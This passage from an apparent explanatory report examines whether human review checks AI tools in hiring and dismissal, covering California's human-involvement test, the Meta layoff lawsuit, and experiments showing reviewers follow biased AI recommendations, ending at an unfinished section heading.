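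These duties apply only when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* explains. A decision falls outside them if a human is sufficiently involved. According to the National Law Review, the human must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
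3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that fails any one of these is treated as having decided without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown.

If the regulations require one person to meet all three conditions, the warehouse's process would fail even though two people handle each flag. The HR specialist analyses the evidence but doesn't decide on the warning, and the manager who has that authority may see only the flag and the label "reviewed by HR". A written warning may not be a significant enough decision for the regulations to apply, but a dismissal through the same process would be. The simplest remedy is to let the specialist cancel a flag or to have the manager check the leave records.

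The test is also stricter than SB 947 about evidence. SB 947 accepts the tool's own data "or" other information, while the privacy regulations require analysis of the output "and" any other relevant information. For an absence, that plainly includes an approved leave record. An employer that wants to stay outside the privacy regulations therefore has a reason to make the fuller check that SB 947 no longer clearly requires.

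The law firm Littler doubts that the necessary human involvement is practical when a tool ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. The National Law Review adds that fairly senior people will probably do the reviews, because reviewers need real authority. Many employers may find it easier to accept the notice and opt-out duties for screening and use human review only for the shortlist.

An employer that passes the test owes the person less information under these regulations, much as driver 3 lost his claim to an explanation because a human had been involved. SB 947 partly makes up for this in dismissals by requiring its own notice if the employer relied primarily on the tool, but rejected applicants get no such notice. Businesses that must carry out risk assessments under the privacy regulations have until 1 April 2028 to send the agency information about those assessments, according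 to Inside Privacy.

### Review afterwards in Colorado, beforehand in New York

Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for human review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable. New York's A9601 would require the review before the decision, but it is a bill, so employers have no duties under it.

If the employer reviews rejections only on request, and 50 of the 950 rejected applicants in the earlier example ask for a review, it has 50 files to read instead of 950, but the other 900 applicants get no review.

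The meaning of "commercially reasonable" is also open to dispute. An employer could argue that it cannot afford to reconsider hundreds of rejections for one vacancy. That argument would be weaker for a single dismissal, where the reviewer may only need to compare six dates with a leave record.

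## Meta's 2026 layoffs: a dispute over what "decided by people" means

Medical and family leave is also central to a lawsuit against Meta. In May 2026 Meta told about 8,000 employees, roughly 10% of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. Twenty-six of them sued in a federal court in California on 13 July, alleging that AI tools scored and ranked staff for the layoffs and treated leave as low output. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. No court has decided which account is true.

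### What the workers allege

The 26 workers suing Meta anonymously include engineers, managers, researchers and designers. All had taken protected leave, about half of them for pregnancy or caregiving, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026). They deny that the layoff list came from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", as quoted in ITPro's *Meta used a constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems to target workers*.

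They claim that Meta instead used several internal systems, listed in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026). These include an AI assistant called Metamate and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents. Other systems calculated productivity from keystrokes, screen content, browser history and email. Dashboards counted the tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) each employee used, and AI tools assisted with performance reviews.

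Scores based on typing or AI use fall when an employee takes leave, unless the employer excludes the absence. One plaintiff says her AI-adoption score dropped because the system counted her leave as a gap, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*. Another says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for layoff. If that is true, the manager either meant to penalise him for the leave or knew that it would lower his scores.

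Meta could still lose some of the claims even if people made every decision. Some of the workers' claims rest on disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it burdens a protected group disproportionately and the job does not require it. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still bring them. Holland & Hart point out that federal law also forbids employers to treat protected leave as a negative factor. A manager who relies on a rating that leave has lowered could break either rule without using AI. California also has new regulations against automated decision systems that have a disparate impact based on disability or sex, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026).

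### Why the judge did not stop the layoffs

The workers had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, a private alternative to court. They asked Judge William Orrick to keep them employed in the meantime, because Meta was due to end the first of their jobs on 22 July. He refused on 17 July.

Orrick found that the workers had raised "serious questions" about the merits but had not shown that they were likely to win. The two sides had submitted sharply conflicting sworn statements, and the case had not yet reached discovery, when parties must hand over evidence. Orrick wrote that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". The workers' lawyers said the order confirmed that the core of the case was moving forward, but the finding of "serious questions" does not establish that Meta used AI to choose anyone for layoff.

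The workers also had to show harm that a later award could not repair. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five harms they claimed. Orrick thought an arbitrator could compensate for four of them, including lost health insurance and unvested shares, with damages or back pay.

The fifth was the loss of immigration status. Four of the workers held visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that this loss was probably irreparable, but he wanted more information and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had selected the four. Outlook Business calls the order partial relief, although it did not delay their layoffs.

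He also said that he might reconsider if the parties provided more evidence "regarding whether and how AI was used", according to a passage the workers' lawyers quoted to CNA. Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, reports that he also said discovery in the arbitrations would be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. The workers were therefore in a weaker position than the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, where the court expected the company to provide proof.

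### Meta's sworn account

Linh Doan, a director in Meta's HR department, gave the company's explanation in a declaration summarised in cxm.world's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*. She says business leaders chose whom to lay off using criteria Meta had fixed before anyone considered names. The criteria were job level, past performance, the latest performance rating, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and place in the management structure. Leaders had to apply one or more of these to their unit and could not deviate from them.

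The table sets her answers beside the allegations. The court has not ruled on any of these points.

| Issue | The workers allege | Doan swears |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | AI systems scored, ranked and selected people | AI did not select anyone, help anyone select, rank employees or calculate performance scores |
| Activity monitoring | Data on keystrokes and screen content fed the selection | Leaders and HR could not see the monitoring tool's data, and Meta launched the tool on 22 April, after some decisions were final |
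| Use of AI | Token counts and AI adoption affected both the selection and performance reviews | Neither was a selection criterion; she does not say whether they affected performance ratings |
| Leave | Meta did not exclude leave from the scores | Leave was not a criterion, and leaders could not see who had taken it |

The gap in the third row matters because performance ratings were among the layoff criteria. Doan denies that AI calculated the scores, but a manager who wrote every rating himself could still have marked someone down because a dashboard showed little use of AI. If the dashboard kept counting during leave, as the workers allege, the leave would have affected the layoffs through a rating that a person wrote.

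Doan's reasons for the four visa holders answer this concern better in some cases than in others. Meta selected Doe 9, a designer, for lacking specialised experience, so a performance rating does not seem to have mattered. Doe 15, an engineer, had a rating that Meta considers below expectations, but Doan says it predated his health condition and leave request. If her dates are right, the leave cannot have lowered his rating.

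Meta chose the other two, both scientists, by job level and then past performance. Doe 4 was on parental leave when Meta notified him, and his 2025 rating was the lowest that still met expectations. Leave could have affected that rating only if he took some of it during 2025. Doe 26 had returned from parental leave less than two weeks before her notice, so it also matters whether any of her leave fell in 2025.

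Doan adds that 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it kept their jobs. That figure means little without the number of leave-takers who lost theirs. Meta selected 1 of 14 (7%) if Doe 4 was the only one, but 7 of 20 (35%) if there were six others. Doan's evidence about Doe 26 is more informative, because Meta cut nearly 40% of Doe 26's team and nobody else it selected there had any history of leave. This makes it less likely that Meta disproportionately selected leave-takers in that team, but doesn't show whether leave lowered Doe 26's own rating.

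The ban on deviating from the criteria may have protected employees from favouritism, but it also limits what "decided by people" can mean. A leader who thought one person's rating was unfair could perhaps choose another criterion for the whole unit, but apparently could not make an exception for that person. If people must apply fixed criteria to ratings they cannot question, a spreadsheet might select mostly the same employees.

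### The August hearing and the arbitrations

The workers also sought a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order to protect their jobs and benefits. On 10 August Meta replied that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that everything the workers wanted was available in the individual arbitrations they had already filed, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

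*US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said at a hearing on 24 August that the workers were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win. He suggested that they pursue their claims in arbitration, including their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. As of early December 2026, no written ruling on the injunction or outcome from any of the arbitrations appears to be public.

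### How a manager could miss the effect of leave

The allegations are unproven, but an invented example shows how such an error could get past a careful manager. A software company has to cut 5 of its 50 engineers and ranks them by tasks completed per week over the last 26 weeks. One engineer spent 12 of those weeks on parental leave and completed 56 tasks in the other 14, or 4 a week. The system divides 56 by 26 and scores her 2.2. A colleague who worked all 26 weeks and completed 3 tasks a week scores 3.0, so he ranks above her although she works faster.

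If the manager who makes the cuts sees her score but no leave record, he cannot tell absence from poor work, because an engineer who worked all 26 weeks and finished only 56 tasks would also score 2.2. If he totals the task log, he gets 56 and concludes that the score is right. Her team leader would know that she had been away, but an executive choosing among 50 people might not.

If he also has the leave record, he can divide by 14 and get 4.0. He also needs to know how the system treats leave, or he might correct a score that already excludes it. Seeing the record could also lead him to hold the leave against her. Meta's rule that leaders could not see leave status would prevent this, but it would also stop them from noticing that leave had lowered a rating.

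The company can avoid both problems by having someone outside the decision remove leave from everyone's scores first. The manager then sees 4.0 and isn't told that she was away. A score based on 14 weeks is less reliable than one based on 26, so he should also know that hers rests on less data, although he may infer an absence from this.

A manager who receives only the finished ranking sees that she is 48th of 50, but not her task count or how many weeks it covers. Even if he has full authority to take her off the list, he may have no reason to do so unless he knows her work.

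Correcting a ranking also affects other people. In the warehouse case, cancelling the wrong flag spared one worker a warning and harmed nobody else. Here the company still has to cut five engineers, so if the manager takes the engineer in 48th place off the layoff list, the one in 45th place, who may also have taken leave, loses his job. The company therefore needs to correct all the scores before it ranks anyone, because a manager who fixes only the errors he notices may shift the layoff to someone whose error he missed.

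### The records that would show who decided

Meta holds most of the evidence about how it chose whom to lay off. The table lists records that could show whether its leaders exercised judgment, and what the public has seen of each.

| Record | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria, with dates | Whether leaders fixed them before they saw any names | Doan's list, and her statement that they did |
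| Performance reviews and the data behind them | Whether AI use affected ratings, and whether managers excluded leave | Ratings for Does 4 and 15, without the underlying data |
| Drafts of the layoff list | Who added or removed each name, and whether the list began as a software ranking | No known drafts |
| Notes from the time of the decision | Why a leader chose one person over another | Reasons for four workers, which Meta filed two months after notifying them |
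| Access logs | Whether leaders opened AI tools, monitoring data or leave records | Doan's denials |
| Selection rates with and without leave | Whether people who took leave lost their jobs more often | Partial figures for two groups |

The drafts would probably be the most useful evidence. If an early draft matched a software ranking name for name and the leaders changed nothing, Meta would struggle to show that they had done more than approve it. If the drafts began with leaders' own proposals and the notes explained later changes, Meta's account would be much stronger. The notes would need to date from the time of the decision, because a reason first written down after a lawsuit could be an after-the-fact justification.

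None of these records would be enough alone. Access logs might confirm that no leader opened an AI tool, but they would not show whether AI use had influenced a rating months earlier. An investigator would have to trace the rating to the data the manager used and compare the dates with the leave records to find that out.

The arbitrations may bring out some of this evidence, but not necessarily in public. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026) explains that arbitration is confidential and that workers must bring their claims one by one. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer whom Reuters interviewed, says a worker who proves that a system discriminates has no way to share this with other employees. Each of the 26 might therefore have to obtain the same records separately.

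## The University of Washington experiment: reviewers who followed biased recommendations

In the Meta dispute, outsiders cannot see what managers looked at or how it influenced them. In an experiment, researchers can choose what each reviewer sees and compare similar decisions made with and without a tool. Wilson and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025 with 528 people who picked job candidates to interview. Participants showed no significant racial preference when they worked alone, but when a simulated AI tool favoured one racial group, they usually favoured that group too.

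### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid each of them $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. Each participant completed four hiring scenarios. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers chose this limit, about a minute per qualified candidate, to resemble real screening.

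The experiment used 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs with average pay of roughly $110,000 to $135,000, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low-status jobs that paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher. Each participant saw only one of the two groups.

Four of the five candidates had similar qualifications. All four were men; two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They then added names and memberships that signalled race, such as a post in an Asian student union. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him.

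A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to give two places to one racial group and one to the other, so the researchers measured how often white candidates got two places. If participants had no racial preference, that would happen about half the time.

The first scenario had no AI recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross showed whether the tool recommended each candidate. Neutral recommendations went to one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones went to both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers copied the moderate bias from real language models. They had three models rank résumés with the same work histories but different names, and white candidates made up about 74% of the top tenth for high-status jobs. Some participants saw recommendations with this bias, and others saw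 an equal bias towards non-white candidates.

The 575 people recruited completed 2,300 scenarios. The researchers dropped 345 in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in how often the tool recommended each group. This left 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

### How closely participants followed the tool

The table shows how often the tool favoured white candidates, and the predicted probability that participants did so, from the researchers' statistical model.

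| Recommendations | Tool, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | Tool, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
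| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between their choices and the tool's. For high-status jobs, an employer who paid these people to check a moderately biased tool would have got about the same racial balance as from the tool alone. The balance would have been better if the participants had seen no recommendations.

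Participants resisted severely biased recommendations a little. For high-status jobs, they favoured white candidates 49% of the time without AI and 90% of the time when the tool always favoured them. Always following the tool would have raised the rate by 51 percentage points. The actual increase was about 10 points, or roughly a fifth, smaller. Participants reduced the effect by about the same share when the tool always favoured non-white candidates.

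If white candidates got two of the three interview places in 90 of 100 scenarios and one place in the other 10, they would fill 190 of the 300 places (63%, not 90%). However, 95% of the white candidates would get an interview, compared with 55% of the equally qualified non-white candidates.

A few of the individual comparisons could be due to chance. In low-status jobs, for example, moderate bias towards non-white candidates lowered the figure from 41% to 23%, which was not a statistically significant change. But the direction was the same for every kind of biased recommendation, and the largest effects are much too large to be explained by chance.

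### Participants who thought the advice was poor

After the hiring task, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been. Even participants who rated the quality as poor had followed them. In high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased towards non-white candidates reduced this group's probability of favouring white candidates by 44.6 percentage points, compared with 40 points for participants overall.

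This figure is much less certain than the main results. Only about 8% of participants rated the advice poor, and roughly a quarter of those would have seen this combination of job and bias, so the figure is probably based on about ten people. Participants also rated the recommendations only once, at the end, so those who rated them poor may not have distrusted the tool while they were choosing.

Among the 15% who said the recommendations were not important, severe bias that matched common stereotypes (white men recommended for high-status jobs and non-white men for low-status ones) changed choices by only 4 points on average. The reverse bias changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at resisting a bias they recognise. They cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which participants relied less on biased advice if they noticed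 the bias.

The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed any bias, so the experiment does not show that participants accepted it willingly. Kyra Wilson's statement in the University of Washington's press release is therefore too strong: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results do suggest that an employer should not rely on reviewers' own accounts of how much a tool influenced them.

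### The implicit association test

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. In this five-minute test, people sort words and faces (or surnames) into categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "white" and "competent" share a key than when "Black" and "competent" do, they are assumed to associate competence more strongly with white people. Some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training.

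The press release says that "bias dropped 13%" when participants took the test first, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006). However, none of the comparisons between particular groups of participants showed a significant difference.

The 13% is the largest of three changes that the researchers describe as trends. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first were 13.0 percentage points more likely to favour Black candidates and 12.7 points more likely to favour Hispanic ones. For low-status jobs, they were 12.6 points less likely to favour Asian candidates, which counts as a move away from the stereotype but disadvantages Asian applicants for those jobs.

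These changes are also averages over all the scenarios, including those with neutral recommendations or none. The analysis found no evidence that the change depended on what the tool recommended (p = 0.62), so it does not show that the test made people more resistant to a biased tool. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either. The test is inexpensive, but employers have little reason to rely on it. The Graz experiment offers more direct evidence on how to prepare reviewers.

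### How far the results apply to workplaces

Not all the participants were recruiters, and the largest group, 39%, reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing employees. Experience did not significantly help predict participants' choices, but the question combined hiring with managing, so this result is weak evidence about professional recruiters. They might be more careful because they answer for their decisions, or less careful because they have hundreds of applications to read. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), and Kaya and Bogers found in Danish field data that recruiters partly corrected a tool's output.

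Participants also had no record of the tool's past accuracy and never found out whether a recommendation had been good. A recruiter who uses the same software for a year might learn its weaknesses, but only if somebody tells her how the people she invited and rejected turned out. The "realistic" level of bias is also a limited guide to bias in real hiring tools, since the three models behind it shared the same base model and none was a commercial hiring product.

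The results may overstate how well reviewers would perform in practice, because the study discarded 345 scenarios and an employer can't discard its inattentive reviews. In 15% of all scenarios, participants chose to interview somebody whose résumé was for a different occupation and whom the tool never recommended.

Every résumé showed names and group memberships, which an employer could hide. This would prevent reviewers from acting on their own racial preferences, but these participants showed little sign of any. Reviewers could still follow the tool's recommendations, and they would be unable to see a racial pattern in them. Hiding names from reviewers but not from the tool could therefore weaken the check.

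The most important limitation is that the main candidates were about equally qualified, although the résumés for home health aides still differed noticeably in their ratings. Participants who followed the tool therefore did not choose weaker candidates, and it was reasonable to use its recommendation to break a tie. The experiment does not show that reviewers would invite a clearly worse candidate on a tool's recommendation. It also does not measure a catch rate in the sense used earlier, because no individual recommendation was wrong.

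Real screening probably produces many such ties. When 1,000 people apply for 50 interviews, the applicants ranked 50th and 80th may be almost impossible to tell apart, and a small bias in the tool can determine which of them gets an interview.

### Why reviewers could not see the bias in a single case

A reviewer might see that the tool has recommended two white men and rejected two Black men, read all four résumés, and find both white candidates well qualified. The recommendations would look fine to her, and they could easily have come from an unbiased tool, because picking two of the four at random would produce two men of the same group a third of the time.

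Moderate bias was even harder to notice, because each participant saw only one scenario with it. More time or authority would not have revealed the pattern. Checking the recommendations against the résumés would not have helped either, because the résumés supported every recommendation. A reviewer who worked this way could meet all three conditions in California's privacy regulations and still miss the bias.

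Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, distinguish two kinds of fairness that help explain this. Individual fairness means a tool gives similar predictions for people with the same attributes. Group fairness means groups, such as those defined by race or sex, get proportionally similar outcomes. A reviewer can sometimes check individual fairness by comparing two files, but checking group fairness requires validating the tool.

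An invented example shows how many files it can take to detect a difference between groups. An employer has 800 similarly qualified applicants, 400 white and 400 Black, and 20 recruiters who each review 20 applicants from each group. The tool recommends 30% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants. A typical recruiter sees recommendations for six white and four Black applicants. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap of at least two would occur more than half the time, so the recruiter has no reason to be suspicious. In total, the tool recommends 120 white and 80 Black applicants, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

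### Monitoring outcomes by group

Case-by-case review therefore needs statistics on outcomes by group alongside it. The employer should count both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions, because the comparison shows what the reviewers contributed. In the example, the results might look like this:

| | White applicants (400) | Black applicants (400) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 120 (30%) | 80 (20%) | 10 points |
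| Recruiters invite | 116 (29%) | 84 (21%) | 8 points |

The recruiters removed a fifth of the gap, about the same share as participants did under severe bias in high-status jobs. If the employer counted only the final invitations, it would see the 8-point gap but not know whether the tool or the recruiters caused it. It might assume that the recruiters had fixed the problem if it counted only the recommendations.

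In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to divide this work. In their hiring example, a tool scores recorded interviews and may underrate applicants whose first language is not English, because its transcripts of their speech contain more errors. The hiring manager checks individual applicants and can ignore a score. A technician watches a dashboard that shows, among other things, whether ratings shift for particular groups. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is really one of fairness. Both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the tool.

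They need that power because the recruiters can't fix a group-level gap by overriding recommendations. The statistics show that the tool recommended too few Black applicants, but not which of the 320 it rejected should have been recommended. Picking some of them by race to balance the figures could itself be unlawful discrimination. The employer needs to stop using the scores, correct the tool and score everyone again, as in the layoff example.

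Someone also has to decide how large a gap is too large. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a vendor that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the vendor's view of fairness would bind the employer's reviewers. EU law does not clearly settle this. An employer would do well to choose its own threshold before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to explain away a gap it finds later.

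A gap does not prove that the tool is biased, because real groups of applicants, unlike the similarly qualified ones in the example, may differ in relevant experience. The employer therefore has to compare people with similar qualifications. It also needs data on race, sex and other characteristics, which some applicants will not provide. The person who monitors the figures can hold this data separately, so that recruiters never see it in an individual file.

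A small employer with 40 applicants a year would also have to wait a long time for a clear result. It could instead use the researchers' test for bias in language models, or ask the vendor to, by giving the tool the same work histories under different names and comparing the rankings. This needs no real applicants and removes differences in qualifications, but it detects only bias linked to what the tester changes. A tool that treats every name alike could still mark people down for career breaks, so the tester would have to vary those too.

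## The European Commission's experiment with hiring professionals

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of software that employers use to hire, manage and dismiss people. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight prevents discrimination. They asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, and told some of them that their AI tool took gender and nationality into account. These professionals followed its advice as often as others followed a tool built to be fair.

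### What the AI Act requires

The Act treats most tools for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and staff monitoring as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these tools so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

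In the warehouse example, the vendor would have to let the HR specialist see that attendance caused the flag and give her a way to reject the flag. The employer would have to choose someone who knows what the attendance figure leaves out and has the power to cancel the warning. But neither article sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, so an employer could comply with both and still not know whether its reviewers improve decisions.

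These duties were due to apply to employment tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until December 2027, people who want to challenge an automated rejection will still have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

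The amendment also weakens a separate duty on AI literacy. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough; they only have to take measures to support their learning. But employers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That should make it easier to monitor outcomes by group.

### How the experiment worked

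For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and they got 61 right on average. For the lending part, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much of the 300 to pay back. Applicants paid back 108 on average.

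The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 706 HR professionals chose whom to hire and 705 bankers chose whom to lend to, each picking one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI recommendations, a third used the fair tool and a third used the generic one. The tools graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses. With the generic tool, a man might have two pluses beside his gender and a woman two minuses, so the bias was visible. The researchers had also warned the participants who used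 this tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The researchers paid HR participants according to how many sums their chosen applicant had got right. Participants therefore had a financial reason to pick the applicant they thought had got the most sums right, but no financial reason to be fair. Real recruiters also have to think about anti-discrimination law.

### How often the professionals followed the tools

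Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was no higher for the fair tool than for the generic one. Participants in the University of Washington experiment followed their tool much more closely, perhaps because the candidates were equally qualified and there was little else to distinguish them.

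The table shows how many sums the applicants in the hiring part got right, on average.

| Tool | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the tool recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals chose no better than chance, with or without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, which automation research calls disuse, and not automation bias. That conclusion fits those who had the generic tool, which would have helped them choose applicants who were better at addition. Those who had the fair tool lost little by ignoring it, because its recommendations were barely better than chance. The figures probably overstate how well both tools work, since the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants.

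### What happened to the discrimination

The professionals who worked without AI slightly favoured women. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. Participants also favoured applicants from their own country by 3.5 percentage points and, whatever their own nationality, favoured Germans by another 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point preference could be due to chance. For German professionals, the two preferences add up to about 6 points against Italian applicants, while for Italian professionals they roughly cancel out. These preferences came mainly from the HR professionals, and the bankers showed no clear bias by gender or nationality.

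With the generic tool, the preference for women became a preference for men, and Italians became less likely to be chosen. The researchers published these effects as charts, without exact figures. The evidence is stronger for nationality than for gender. In their full report, Gaudeul and colleagues find that the tool's gender grades had only a marginal influence, and that the shift towards men occurred among male professionals.

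The gender gap disappeared with the fair tool, but German professionals still disfavoured Italians. The tool graded neither gender nor nationality, so it is unclear why it reduced only one bias.

A smaller gap does not always mean people are judging more fairly. The generic tool favoured men and the HR professionals favoured women, so the two biases partly offset each other. The same tool would probably have widened the gap among recruiters who favoured men.

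The warning about the generic tool also seems to have had little effect on participants' opinion of it. They considered it as fair as the fair tool, rating both at around 3 out of 4 in the HR group. Participants who said they had relied on a tool were no more likely to have followed it. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias in general, and these reviewers had received a much more specific warning.

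### Do people follow advice that fits a stereotype?

One possible explanation is selective adherence, in which people follow a tool's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach take the idea from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found that people were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment if it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Selective adherence would seriously weaken a human check, because a reviewer would correct the tool's mistakes about some applicants and approve the same mistakes about others.

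The Commission's researchers conclude that professionals followed the generic tool more often when it matched their preferences, but their data are mixed. Participants who said before the task that they preferred Italians chose more Italians. This link should have been stronger with the pro-German tool if people had followed it selectively, but it was about as strong without the tool. The full report is also inconsistent about whether the tool's pro-German bias influenced German or Italian professionals more.

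Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested the idea more directly in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. Their participants, mostly in Germany, assessed applicants for two jobs, a manager and a software developer. For each job they saw eight men, each with a photo, name, age, qualifications and a score out of 100. Two of the men had Turkish names, and each had an equally qualified German counterpart. Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair, while the other half saw scores about 10 points lower for the Turkish applicant.

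The published averages imply that participants who saw the biased scores narrowed the 10-point gap by about 6 points. Those who saw fair scores also adjusted them in the Turkish applicants' favour, by a little under 2 points, so only about 4 points of the correction were a response to the bias. Some of the roughly 40% who reported the bias may have been guessing, because 12% of those who saw fair scores also said the tool had favoured Germans.

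To look for selective adherence, the researchers compared three measures of participants' attitudes towards Turkish people with how much they changed the scores for each job. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. People with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the manager scores more, but this explained about 2% of the variation in those changes. With six comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The analysis also appears to include participants who saw fair scores, and it counts changes in either direction, so it can't show that prejudiced people left the biased scores unchanged.

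The researchers also found that people with more negative feelings were less likely to report a bias, but this explained only about 5% of the differences. Most participants were students or employees with no HR experience, so professional recruiters might behave differently. Neither experiment rules out selective adherence, but an employer would probably gain little by screening its reviewers for prejudice.

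### What the professionals said about their employers

The Commission's researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven people took part in follow-up workshops. Several interviewees said they would follow their organisation's instructions even if these favoured certain groups. One asked whose perspective the tool should take, the candidate's or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

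Interviewees were happy to let AI process data but less willing to let it guide decisions about people. They especially doubted it could judge an interview. They wanted to know why the tool had given a grade and whether their past decisions had turned out well. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the tool.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are. But if many reviewers put the company's wishes above their own sense of fairness, what the employer tells them matters a great deal. A manager who introduces a tool as finding "the kind of people who do well here" gives recruiters a reason to approve its biases. The manager could instead tell them that the company does not want anyone marked down for being Italian.

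### Written guidance on when to override

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend telling reviewers when, why and how to override a tool, and having them explain each override. They also suggest reviewers concentrate on what only a human can judge. The table shows what such guidance might look like for a recruiter.

| What she finds | What she does | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| The tool missed a qualification listed on the CV | Corrects the data and has the applicant scored again | The qualification and where she found it |
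| A work sample the tool never received contradicts the score | Overrides if the sample would change the result under the job's stated criteria | The sample and the criterion |
| The tool marks people down for their gender or nationality | Stops using its scores for every applicant and reports the problem | The characteristic, and when and to whom she reported it |
| She feels that another applicant would fit in better | Leaves the recommendation unless she can point to evidence about the job | The evidence, if there is any |

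In the experiment, the third row would have applied to every recommendation from the generic tool. Participants could only choose between two applicants, so they could not stop the tool or report it.

If recruiters must explain why they override the AI but not why they agree with it, they can save time by agreeing, and the check may become symbolic. Employers can avoid this by asking recruiters to note briefly what they checked, whether or not they agree. A court that took the Amsterdam approach would also want to see those notes.

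A written reason can also hide a bias. Suppose a recruiter overrides a fair tool 40 times, and 30 of those overrides replace an Italian with an equally qualified German. She might write "stronger interview" each time, and each note would look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to read all 40 together to see the bias.

### Oversight of the whole system, or of each decision

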